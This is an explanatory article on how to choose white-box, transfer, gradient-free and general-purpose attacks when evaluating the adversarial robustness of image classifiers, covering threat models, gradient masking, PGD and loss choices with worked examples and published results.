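# Choosing Attacks to Evaluate Adversarial Robustness: White-Box, Transfer, Gradient-Free and General-Purpose Attacks

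## What a robustness evaluation measures

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. An adversarial example is an input altered in this way that the model gets wrong. Image classifiers built from neural networks have many adversarial examples, and researchers have proposed various defences that change the training, the network or the handling of the input and are intended to make such examples rare or impossible.

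Evaluators usually test a defence by attacking it. They run one or more attacks on each image in a test set and report the robust accuracy, which is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly afterwards. Some papers instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted inputs on which an attack achieves its goal. How well either percentage measures robustness depends on the attacks used.

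### How an adversarial example comes about

The best-known case comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, correctly labelled a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence. They then moved every pixel value up or down by 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's scale matches the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The new picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

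A classifier computes one score for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, which are the confidences quoted above. The loss measures how badly the model did on an image whose true label is known. The most common loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. It was about 0.55 for the original panda image and at least 4.9 for the altered one, because the model assigned 99.3% to gibbon and therefore at most 0.7% to panda.

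The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one entry for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose slightly. Training uses the gradient with respect to the model's parameters to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image to raise it. Goodfellow and colleagues used only the sign of each entry in the input gradient, adding 0.007 to a pixel value where a rise would increase the loss and subtracting 0.007 where a fall would.

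Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a model's score. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. Moving each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by ε × m × n, which grows with the number of pixels even though no value moves by more than ε. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with ε at 0.031 the score moves by about 95m. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, and if all the weights have size m, it typically moves the score by less than 2m. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for this effect to explain most of their vulnerability. Whether or not this is the whole explanation, it shows how a model can stay accurate under random noise but not under attack.

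### The threat model

No classifier can withstand an attacker who may do anything. For example, an attacker who can change an image without limit could turn a panda into a gibbon, and "gibbon" would then be the correct label. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defence. They argue that without one, the claim is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

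The attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). In some settings, one kind of error matters most. For example, the maker of a malware detector worries much more about malicious programs that pass as harmless than about the reverse.

The attacker's capability is usually limited by a perturbation budget, which requires the altered input x′ to lie within a distance ε of the original x. For images, the most common distance is the ℓ∞ ("l-infinity") distance, the largest change to any single pixel value. The running example uses CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, with a budget of 8 on the usual 0–255 pixel scale, written 8/255 or about 0.031. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained and tested a network at this budget in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. RobustBench,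 a public leaderboard covering more than 120 models, also uses this budget, with untargeted attacks.

The perturbation budget must be small enough that an image keeps its true label. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 on a 0–1 scale. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which a classifier can label correctly for only one class, so the 70% was the result of a weak attack.

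Carlini and colleagues concede that limiting an attacker to small ℓ∞ changes matches real threats poorly, since real attackers are seldom bound by such a limit. They defend the limit because it is precise, and because a model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly also fail under more realistic conditions.

The last part is the attacker's knowledge of the model. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker doesn't have this knowledge and may see only the model's outputs, which could be confidence values or just the predicted class. The number of queries may also be limited. In the running example, the attacker is white-box and wants any wrong label.

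### Two formulas, and why nobody can usually compute them

With a threat model fixed, robustness becomes a definite quantity. Carlini and colleagues give two common definitions. The first is the expected worst-case loss within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')\le\epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\right]$$

Here x is an image with true label y, f is the model, D is the distance and L is the loss. For each image, the formula takes the highest loss that any altered version within the budget produces, then averages these losses over all images. If L is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the result is one minus the true robust accuracy.

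The second definition is the mean minimum distance to an adversarial example:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{x'\in A_{x,y}} D(x,x')\right]$$

The set A contains every input for which the attack succeeds, meaning all x′ with f(x′) ≠ y for an untargeted attack, or all x′ with f(x′) = t for an attack with target class t. This version measures how much the attacker must change the input to succeed, with no budget fixed in advance.

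The two can disagree about which model is better. Take three images whose nearest adversarial examples, in units of 1/255, lie at distances 3, 10 and 20 for one model and at 1, 1 and 40 for another. The second model has the larger mean distance, 14 against 11. At a budget of 8, though, the first model is robust on two images and the second on only one. (Some papers use the median distance, which here would favour the first model.)

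Both formulas are hard to compute because they require searching for an extreme value. Even if pixel values must be whole numbers, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 settings within the budget, so a single image has up to about $10^{3780}$ candidates. Following the gradient is far faster than trying them all, but the loss has many separate peaks, and following it from one starting point is not guaranteed to reach the highest.

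Mądry and colleagues restarted a gradient attack from 100,000 random points around individual images and found many distinct peaks in the loss, all of very similar height. They took this as evidence that the attack comes close to the best any gradient method can do. They acknowledge that this does not rule out an isolated higher peak that none of the runs reached.

An evaluator can estimate ordinary accuracy by averaging over a few hundred or a few thousand random images, but a worst case may be far too rare to find by random sampling. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials, where a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. A proof can verify robustness exactly, but they judged exact verification often intractable even for networks of modest size.

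### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

An attack replaces the maximum in the first formula with one particular candidate. If the model misclassifies that candidate, an adversarial example exists for that image. If the model classifies it correctly, there may still be an adversarial example that the attack did not find. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy on the images tested. A measured minimum distance is also an upper bound, because a closer adversarial example may exist.

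Stronger attacks lowered the upper bound on robust accuracy for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. Its accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images and 56.1% against the single gradient-sign step described above. Projected gradient descent, which takes several small steps and brings the image back inside the budget after each one, reduced accuracy to 50.0% with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20. The network and budget were the same for every attack, and 45.8% is still only an upper bound. RobustBench therefore aims to show the best known robust accuracy for each model and invites outsiders to submit stronger attacks.

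*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point in terms of risk, meaning average loss. Risk measured with an attack can only err by being too low, and testing more images does not correct this. More images do shrink the error in an ordinary test score, which is equally likely to be too high or too low. The paper calls the gap between true and measured risk the model's "obscurity" to that attack. A high robustness score can therefore mean that the model has few adversarial examples or that the attack is bad at finding them, and an evaluator cannot tell which from the score alone.

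Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to show that a defence can be bypassed, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal for this reason. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described the same difficulty in computer security in 1975, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which Levchenko (2017) excerpts in the lecture slides *Principles*. They wrote that a system must prevent *all* unauthorised actions, and that no general method for building large systems guaranteed this.

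Failed attacks are evidence of robustness, but only to the extent that they would have succeeded if the model had adversarial examples. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether an evaluation's attacks would have found such examples.

### Gradient masking

A model that withstands an attack is often still not robust, because the defence has damaged the gradients the attack relies on without removing the adversarial examples. This is called gradient masking. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the term for defences that produce a model without "useful gradients".

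An example with a single input number makes the idea clear; *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) has a similar illustration. The original input is 0, and the attacker can move it by up to 1. A curve plots the model's probability for the correct class, and the label flips where the curve drops below one half, at 0.6. In an undefended model the curve slopes gently down from 0, for example as 1/(1 + e^(−5(0.6 − x))). Its slope at 0 is about −0.23, so the attacker knows which way to move the input and can get it past 0.6 in a few steps.

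Replacing the 5 with 500 makes the curve flat at almost exactly 1 until it drops sharply at 0.6. The slope at 0 is then about $10^{-128}$ in size, which rounds to zero in single precision, so a gradient attack that starts there does not move. The second model's measured robustness is therefore perfect, but it is no more robust than the first, because both models label each input the same way.

OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes a classifier that reports "airplane" instead of "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". A tiny change to the image no longer changes the output, so the gradient carries no information, but the model still mistakes the same images for cats.

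Masking also occurs when the gradient is noisy or points in a useless direction, and the designers of a defence may not have intended it. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on the probabilities produced by an earlier one, is an example. It stopped a one-step gradient attack run directly on the defended model, but *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* reports that the same attack worked when its adversarial examples were built on a separate, undistilled model and then transferred to the defended one. The defended model therefore still had adversarial examples that the direct attack had failed to find.

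### What the attacker knows

Carlini and colleagues argue that an evaluator should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, even in a black-box threat model. They are applying Kerckhoffs' principle, long accepted in cryptography, that a cipher should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public.

A defense can legitimately keep some secrets, as a cryptographic system does with its key. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender be able to replace the secret easily if it leaks, and that an attacker be unable to extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn anew for each input meet both conditions, provided the attacker knows their distribution. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. The parameters of a trained network seem a poor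 secret by the first condition alone, since replacing them means retraining.

The possible benefits of secrecy are a weak reason to evaluate a defence as if nobody will ever find out how it works. Saltzer and Schroeder, who favoured open design, recorded the view that a secret design makes a system harder to break into and increases an attacker's risk of being caught. That may be a good reason for a company not to publish its defence.

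Assuming that the attacker knows more also makes the result more general. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can by ignoring the extra information, so if no white-box attack within the budget can succeed, no black-box attack can either. The reverse does not hold. When Mądry and colleagues built the 7-step attack on an ordinarily trained copy of their network and tried the resulting images on the defended one, accuracy was 86.0%, barely below the 87.3% on clean images. An evaluator who had run only that attack would have reported 86% for a network whose true robust accuracy is at most 45.8%.

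This implication concerns which adversarial examples exist, and a particular run may not find them. Under gradient masking, a white-box attack can fail where a black-box attack succeeds, as happened with distillation. A white-box evaluation therefore needs attacks that do not rely on the defended model's gradients, even though the attacker has access to them.

By 2019 mistakes of this sort were common. Most published defences had been broken soon after publication, and Athalye and colleagues had found that seven of the nine they examined from one 2018 conference relied on masked gradients. In response, Carlini and colleagues, a group that included both people who built defences and people known for breaking them, wrote their guidance. It centres on a checklist of errors that had each allowed ineffective defences to pass evaluation. They asked readers not to follow the checklist mechanically,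 because a completely ineffective defence could probably satisfy every item.

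## Choosing the attacks from the defence's claim

Carlini and colleagues start from the defence's claim rather than working down the checklist. The claim specifies what the attacker may do, and they then ask how such an attacker would try to refute it.

### From the claim to a list of attacks

A claim is usable if an experiment could refute it. "This training method improves robustness" is too vague. In the running example, a better claim is that an attacker who knows the whole model and changes no pixel value by more than 8/255 will fail on at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images. This claim specifies the threat model and rightly leaves out how the attacker searches. Carlini and colleagues point out that hardly any realistic attacker could compute 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000, so a claim that holds only against attacks with few steps is of little use.

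The next step is to list what might defeat this particular defence. *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018), a web page that the 2019 guidance replaced, called this by far the most important part of an evaluation. Carlini's analogy is a cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places, which anyone can break by shifting back by 13. Changing the shift to 14 stops the known attack without making the cipher more secure. A defence can likewise stop published attacks through a small change that a new attack could easily allow for. Carlini estimated that the defences in well over half of the more than 200 papers then available already withstood existing attacks, so one more such result showed no progress.

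Some defences compress each image as a JPEG file before classifying it. Compression rounds numbers off, which leaves an ordinary white-box attack without a useful gradient, so the list of attacks should include a white-box attack that uses an approximate gradient instead. An attacker could also build adversarial examples on the same network without the compression, which may still work once compressed, or ignore gradients and search using the model's outputs. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) tested such a defence on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 budget in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*. Its accuracy fell from 80.9% on clean images to 3.2% under a many-step attack with an approximate gradient, and to 0.0% under one of their score-based attacks.

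*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined published defences by first reading each paper for reasons why the defence might still be vulnerable, whatever its own evaluation had found, and then building attacks based on those suspicions.

The evaluator picks attacks from the list that would fail for different reasons. A gradient attack fails when the gradients are misleading, and a transfer attack fails when the substitute model has different weaknesses. A score-based attack fails when the confidence values are too noisy, and a hard-label attack fails when it runs out of queries. Misleading gradients could explain every failure if the evaluator has tried only gradient attacks, but they explain only part of the result if all four kinds have failed, which makes real robustness more plausible.

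### Attacks that measure and attacks that check

White-box attacks, adapted to the defence where necessary, measure robustness. They use everything the threat model lets the attacker know, so they should give the lowest robust accuracy and therefore the tightest upper bound on the defence's true robustness. Transfer, gradient-free and random attacks use less information, so they should succeed less often, and they mainly serve to check the white-box result. Carlini and colleagues add that a gradient-free attack should succeed on very few images where a gradient attack fails. If there are many such images, the gradient attack is missing adversarial examples, probably because of gradient masking.

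A transfer attack measures robustness so poorly that it can fail to distinguish a defended network from an undefended one. Dong and colleagues compared an undefended network with an adversarially trained one, meaning one trained on adversarial examples. Examples transferred from a third network left the undefended network with 70.3% accuracy and the adversarially trained one with 70.2%. The same attack run directly on each network left them with 0.0% and 48.3%, respectively.

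A transfer attack can be very informative as a check, though. In *Adversarial Robustness via Stochastic Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity*, Fidel, Bitton and colleagues (2020) proposed a defence that deliberately flattens the loss around the training images, which brings the gradients there close to zero. They cited the 2019 guidance and ran generic gradient attacks, a hard-label attack, transfer attacks and two attacks they describe as adaptive. They measured their attack budgets in ℓ2 distance, the straight-line distance between two images.

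At a large budget on CIFAR-10, projected gradient descent (PGD) run directly on Fidel and colleagues' combined model left its accuracy at 67%, while PGD examples built on an undefended model left it at 22%. At a smaller budget, the figures were 73% and 53%. The transfer attack used no knowledge of the defence but lowered accuracy much more than the white-box attack, which is the usual sign of gradient masking. Fidel and colleagues nevertheless concluded that transfer attacks do not work against their models. At the large budget, their results support a robust accuracy of at most 22%.

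Random noise is a much weaker check. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, tried 100,000 random perturbations within the budget on each CIFAR-10 test image. This lowered one network's accuracy only from 85.8% to 82.7%, while a 100-step gradient attack lowered it to 47.7%. The gradient attack was stronger, as it should be, but only a badly broken one would have failed this check.

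A check can also find nothing wrong because the evaluator ran it badly. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) studies input diversity, a common component of transfer attacks. In the version studied, it resizes the image as the attack runs. Leaving it on by default can weaken adversarial examples built on a robust substitute model, which makes the defence look better than it is.

Too few queries can do the same for a gradient-free attack. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports that gradient attacks succeeded in 31.2–37.2% of attempts on its malware detector. Square, a score-based attack, succeeded in 24.3%, and HopSkipJump, a hard-label attack, in 18.7%. The paper presents the consistency of these results as evidence of genuine robustness. This order is expected, but Square and HopSkipJump averaged only 2,847 and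 1,923 queries. Carlini and colleagues do not consider more than 100,000 queries unusual for attacks on image classifiers, so a longer search might have succeeded more often.

### The 2019 checklist

The checklist of Carlini and colleagues sorts common flaws roughly into three tiers.

| Tier | Items about the choice of attacks | Other items |
|---|---|---|
| Severe flaws | Adaptive attacks on the whole defence, with the loss changed where needed; the strongest attacks for the threat model; some combination of black-box, transfer and random-noise attacks; confirmation, image by image, that adaptive attacks do best | A precise threat model; accuracy on clean images; released code and models; basic sanity tests; a curve of attack success against budget; full attack settings |
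| Common pitfalls | A diverse set without near-duplicates; at least one gradient-free and one hard-label attack; a transfer attack from a similar substitute; averaging over any randomness; approximate gradients for non-differentiable steps; broad tests for general defences | Convergence tests; a search over attack settings; comparison with earlier work |
| Special cases | At least 10,000 random perturbations per image; both targeted and untargeted attacks; trials of any new attack on models known to be weak | Provable bounds; tests with parts of the defence removed; other domains; per-example reporting |

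A mistake in the top tier can invalidate a robustness claim altogether. Mistakes in the middle tier can hide an ineffective defence, though some do not apply to large groups of defences. The bottom tier applies to fewer evaluations still. Adaptive attacks therefore matter most. The top tier lists only "some combination" of the checking attacks, and the lower tiers give the details, such as which substitute model to use and how much random noise to try.

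Carlini and colleagues call the items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. An ineffective defence could pass every item, and some of the strongest defences of the time, including the network of Mądry and colleagues, did not satisfy them all. The list dates from February 2019, when Carlini and colleagues already expected the common flaws to change. When an evaluation skips an item, it is useful to ask what that test could have revealed about this particular defence.

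### Near-duplicates and attacks used in training

The basic iterative method (BIM) takes repeated small gradient-sign steps, and PGD does nearly the same thing from a random starting point. If unhelpful gradients cause one to fail, the other will usually fail too, so reporting both adds little evidence. Dong and colleagues left PGD out of their benchmark for this reason.

The choice of attacks should depend on why each might fail, and two closely related attacks can fail for different reasons. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, attacked face-recognition networks that had various privacy defences. On one of them, a gradient attack that raises the cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 78.2%. The same attack with a different loss, aimed at particular wrong labels, left it at 0%. Further attacks on the cross-entropy loss would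 probably have failed on the same images.

An attack used in training is also a poor test on its own, because the network may have learned to make that particular attack fail. Jiang and colleagues trained a classifier against a second network that produced perturbations from the image alone, without using gradients. The classifier got 94.5% of clean images right, but a 20-step gradient attack reduced its accuracy to 0.01%. Carlini and colleagues apply the rule even to an attack everyone considers the strongest, because it is probably no longer the strongest against a defence tuned to resist it.

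### A minimum set for each kind of claim

Carlini and colleagues use the term general-purpose *defences* for those whose designers claim robustness in general rather than under one particular threat model. A general-purpose *attack* is an attack or test that an evaluator applies unchanged to any defence. The term covers ready-made ensembles such as AutoAttack, which combines four attacks that search for the worst change within a budget. It also covers broad changes to the image, such as rotation, noise and common corruptions. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing general-purpose defences with these broad changes, provided the defender did not train on them.

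| Claim | Attacks that measure | Attacks that check |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-bounded: robust to any change within a stated distance | A many-step white-box attack suited to that distance and tuned to the defence, with at least two different losses | A transfer attack from an undefended version; one score-based and one hard-label attack; random noise |
| Randomised: the defence draws random numbers for each input | A white-box attack that averages gradients over many draws | The same attack with the randomness fixed, which should succeed more often; a transfer attack |
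| Detector: the defence rejects suspicious inputs | A white-box attack whose loss covers the classifier and the detector together | A transfer attack and a hard-label attack, both counting a rejection as a failure; the share of clean inputs rejected |
| Non-differentiable: some step has no useful gradient | A white-box attack with an approximate gradient for that step | A hard-label attack; a transfer attack from the model without that step |
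| Generally robust | White-box attacks under several distances | Rotations and translations, common corruptions and increasing noise, in addition to the checks for a norm-bounded claim |
| API-only: the attacker can send queries but cannot see the model | Score-based and hard-label attacks adapted to the defence, with many queries; a transfer attack from the best substitute the attacker could train | A white-box attack, to show how much a better black-box attack might achieve |

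Most of these entries follow recommendations by Carlini and colleagues. The API-only row extends their reasoning, since their guidance covers only white-box evaluation. In that row, gradient-free and transfer attacks become the main attacks because they are the strongest the attacker can run. The detector row combines their advice to attack the whole defence and to report how often it rejects clean inputs.

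Gradient-free attacks are a weak check on a randomised defence. Dong and colleagues tested one that averages predictions over random noise inside the network. Two score-based attacks left its accuracy at 79.7% and 78.7%, while a white-box attack with averaged gradients reduced it to 23.5%. They think the network's random outputs made the gradient estimates in the score-based attacks useless.

*SmoothShift* (2026), a defence for models that take both images and text, includes a hard selection step that is not differentiable. Its evaluation uses exact gradients wherever they exist, an approximate gradient for the selection, and averaging over randomness. It also tests attacks built for one setting of the defence against another. These were generally weaker than when the settings matched, which helps the defender only if the attacker cannot learn or guess the setting in use.

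### How evaluators choose in practice

The benchmark of Dong and colleagues is about as broad as such a selection gets. It covers 16 models, eight for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet, a much larger collection of images. They ran 15 attacks against these models: five white-box, four transfer, four score-based and two hard-label. Three algorithms appear as both white-box and transfer attacks, so there are 12 different algorithms. Where an attack allowed it, they used both targeted and untargeted versions and both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distances. They gave white-box attacks approximate or averaged gradients where a defence would otherwise have blocked them.

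The benchmark used the same settings for each attack against every defence. This makes the comparison between defences fair, but it conflicts with the advice to tune attacks to the defence under test, and some of the white-box accuracy figures are probably too high as a result. For one defence, an ensemble of networks trained to give diverse predictions, the best white-box attack left 12.2% accuracy and a score-based attack left 2.4%. A benchmark like this can show which kinds of attack are effective against which kinds of defence, but judging a single defence would still require finding out why the white-box attack did worse than the score-based one.

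Defence papers usually use a much smaller set of attacks. Jiang and colleagues included a robustness checklist in an appendix and used gradient attacks with two different losses, transfer attacks, random noise and the attackers they had used in training. The mixture proved useful for a network trained with one of their methods. Its measured accuracy was 80.9% under a 20-step gradient attack and 79.2% with 100 steps, but a 100-step attack with another loss lowered it to 73.5%. Without that last result, the small drop from 80.9% to 79.2% might have suggested that the search had nearly converged.

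*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a module that rescales the signals inside a network. Its main tables report accuracy against the single gradient-sign step, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, the Carlini–Wagner attack (a gradient attack with a different loss), the worst case over these four attacks for each image, and AutoAttack. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the module raised accuracy by 9.5 percentage points against 20-step PGD, 5.0 points in the worst case over the four attacks, and 3.0 points against AutoAttack. The gain against AutoAttack was therefore about two thirds smaller than the gain against 20-step PGD. The main tables include no transfer attack and no attack designed for the module, so it is hard to tell how much of the 3.0-point gain would remain against either.

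Torp and colleagues ran only AutoAttack. They cite the 2019 checklist, including its advice to use adaptive attacks, diverse attacks and convergence tests, and describe AutoAttack as a popular response to this advice. AutoAttack includes diverse attacks and automatic convergence checks, but its settings are fixed, so it cannot replace an attack adapted to the defence.

How much this matters depends on the conclusion being drawn. At a budget of about 8/255, AutoAttack reduced nearly every network that Torp and colleagues tested to 0% accuracy, and no further attack could lower that figure. They also used accuracies at much smaller budgets to predict how much a network reveals about its training images, and a loose upper bound could distort that prediction. For one network at a budget of 0.0025, the best single attack left 26.6% accuracy and all four together left 16.8%. Each attack had failed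 on images where another succeeded, so a fifth might well have lowered the accuracy further.

### Testing a defence outside its claim

Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack refutes a defence only if it stays within the defence's stated threat model. In their example, a defence claims robustness to ℓ2 changes of at most 1.5. Adversarial examples with an ℓ∞ distance below 0.1 would be useful to know about but would not refute that claim. Such examples can far exceed the ℓ2 limit, since changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 moves it an ℓ2 distance of about 5.5.

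Dong and colleagues tested every defence under every threat model they could, whatever the defence's designers had claimed. They wrote that their purpose was "not to contradict the previous results" but to give a fuller picture. The wider testing showed that networks adversarially trained against ℓ∞ changes were also comparatively robust to ℓ2 changes, which they could not have found by testing only the designers' claims.

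The two positions disagree mainly about what a successful attack means, and less about which attacks to run. With the broad approach, readers may treat a table of results as a ranking. The randomised defence above, for instance, was meant for ℓ2 changes, but its 23.5% is an ℓ∞ result. An evaluator can avoid this by reporting tests outside the claim separately and leaving them out of the verdict on the claim. Evaluators can also criticise a claim for being too narrow, since a defence can meet its claim and still be of little practical use. The top tier of the checklist requires justifying the chosen distance limit and, for a defence meant for security, modelling a realistic attacker.

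Deciding which attacks to include is harder when a defence's claim names a method of attack. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) presents a defence that biases what score-based attackers can learn from the model's outputs. Its evaluation uses two adaptive attacks and sensibly takes the more successful one as the main result, but both still rely on the biased scores. An attacker who receives confidence values can also see which class has the highest one, and so can run a hard-label attack with no extra access. An evaluation of the defence should therefore include a hard-label attack, even though it falls outside the claim as worded.

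## White-box attacks

White-box attacks usually determine the main robustness figure in an evaluation, and nearly all of them follow the gradient of a loss with respect to the image. The evaluator chooses the loss, the step size, the number of steps and the starting point, and a poor choice of any of these can make a fragile network look robust.

### Projected gradient descent

PGD is the standard attack for ℓ∞ budgets. It starts from a random point within the budget. At each step it computes the gradient of the loss at the current image, moves every pixel value by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, and brings back any value that has left the permitted range:

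$$x^{(k+1)} = P\left(x^{(k)} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(k)}), y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after k steps and α is the step size. P is the projection, which replaces each pixel value with the nearest valid value within ε of the original pixel.

Suppose an image has three pixels with original values 120, 60 and 3 on the 0–255 scale, and the attack has a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. The permitted ranges are 112–128, 52–68 and 0–11. The last stops at 0 because a pixel value cannot be negative. After a few steps, the values are 127, 55 and 1, and the gradient of the loss there is 0.03, −0.01 and −0.02.

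The signs are plus, minus and minus, so the step leads to 129, 53 and −1. The first value is above its range and the third is below its own, so the projection moves them to 128 and 0, which makes the new image 128, 53 and 0. The values have moved by +1, −2 and −1, so the gradient predicts that the loss will rise by 1 × 0.03 + 2 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.02 = 0.07. PGD then computes a new gradient at this image, where some of the signs may have changed.

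Using only the signs of the gradient makes sense under an ℓ∞ budget, which limits each pixel's change separately, so changing one pixel less doesn't allow the others to change more. An ℓ2 budget limits the combined size of the changes across all pixels, so PGD instead follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length.

The evaluator must compute the gradient through the whole defence, including any processing before or after the network. This requires approximating the gradient where a step is not differentiable and averaging it over random draws where a step is random.

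### Why one step is not enough

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the single-step attack that produced the panda example. It takes one step of size ε from the original image, using a single gradient to push nearly every pixel to one end of its allowed range. This works well if the loss rises almost linearly across the whole budget. If the loss curves, the gradient signs computed at the original image can be wrong further out, and FGSM does not recompute them.

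Carlini and colleagues point out that FGSM was designed to demonstrate the linearity of neural networks, not as a strong test. Many defences resist it almost perfectly. For instance, a weak form of adversarial training can stop it through gradient masking alone.

FGSM is still useful for checking PGD. PGD takes many steps and FGSM takes only one, so PGD should be the stronger attack. If it is weaker, the evaluator has probably set it up wrongly. For example, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, used both attacks on a small neural network that classifies network traffic records, and averaged its accuracy over budgets up to 0.30. The average accuracy was 0.713 under FGSM but 0.761 under PGD with ten steps of 0.01. PGD was still slightly weaker than FGSM with steps of 0.02, at 0.724, but stronger with steps of 0.05, at 0.679.

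Rajhans and Khawarev attribute this to the projection cutting off steps at small budgets, and they consider the effect specific to this kind of data. A simpler explanation is that ten steps of 0.01 can move a value by at most 0.10, a third of the largest budget, while FGSM uses all of it. The same mistake would weaken PGD on images. The number of steps times the step size should comfortably exceed 2ε, the width of a pixel's allowed range.

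### Three losses

The losses below use the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ classes. The correct class is $y$, and $z_{\pi_1}$, $z_{\pi_2}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the three highest logits, in descending order.

$$\mathrm{CE} = -z_y + \log \sum_{j} e^{z_j}$$

$$\mathrm{CW} = -z_y + \max_{i \neq y} z_i$$

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Cross-entropy (CE) rises as the correct class loses probability, but an attacker wants another class to become more probable than the correct one. Suppose a model assigns three classes probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 for one candidate image, and 0.45, 0.55 and 0 for another, with the correct class first. The first image has the higher cross-entropy, 0.92 against 0.80, but the model misclassifies only the second.

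The Carlini–Wagner (CW) loss is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, so it is positive exactly when the model is wrong. The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, from *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), divides the same difference by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. The targeted version replaces the highest wrong logit with the logit of a chosen wrong class t, and the third-highest logit with the average of the third-highest and fourth-highest. Without the second replacement, the loss would be stuck at −1 whenever the target ranked third.

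The division matters because the scale of the logits is arbitrary. For example, if the logits are 6, 4, 1 and 0, with the correct class first, the CE loss is 0.135, the CW loss is −2 and the DLR loss is −0.4. Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes no predictions. The DLR loss stays at −0.4, but the CW loss becomes −200 and the CE loss falls to about $10^{-87}$, which rounds to zero in single precision.

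The gradient of the cross-entropy disappears with it. With $p_i$ as the probability of class i, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i$$

For the original logits, the factor $p_y - 1$ is about −0.126 and the largest other $p_i$ is 0.118, so the gradient is usable. As the correct class's logit lead grows, all the factors shrink towards zero. In single precision, $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1 once the lead is above about 17, and the other probabilities round to exactly 0 at a lead of around 100. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny nonzero gradient works as well as a large one. But the sign of zero is zero, so PGD stops changing the image when the gradient is exactly zero.

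The gradient of the CW loss has no such shrinking factors. However, Croce and Hein note that it still depends on the scale of the logits, so extreme rescaling could in principle mask it too.

The scale of a network's logits can make PGD fail, as happened with a CIFAR-10 network from *Controlling Neural Level Sets* (Atzmon and colleagues, 2019). With the original logits, nearly every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero and PGD achieved very little. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack far more effective without changing the network's decisions.

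### Two results from 2020

Croce and Hein attacked 49 published networks that use no random numbers. Their results for two CIFAR-10 networks have become a standard warning about the choice of loss. One is the Atzmon network, and the other is from *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (Pang and colleagues, 2020). The attack was Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, with a budget of about 8/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

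| Attack | Pang network | Atzmon network |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 93.52 | 81.30 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy, one run | 89.48 | 79.67 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR, nine target classes | 0.00 | 41.16 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy, five random starts | 85.58 | 78.94 |
| Auto-PGD, untargeted DLR, five random starts | 0.49 | 44.50 |

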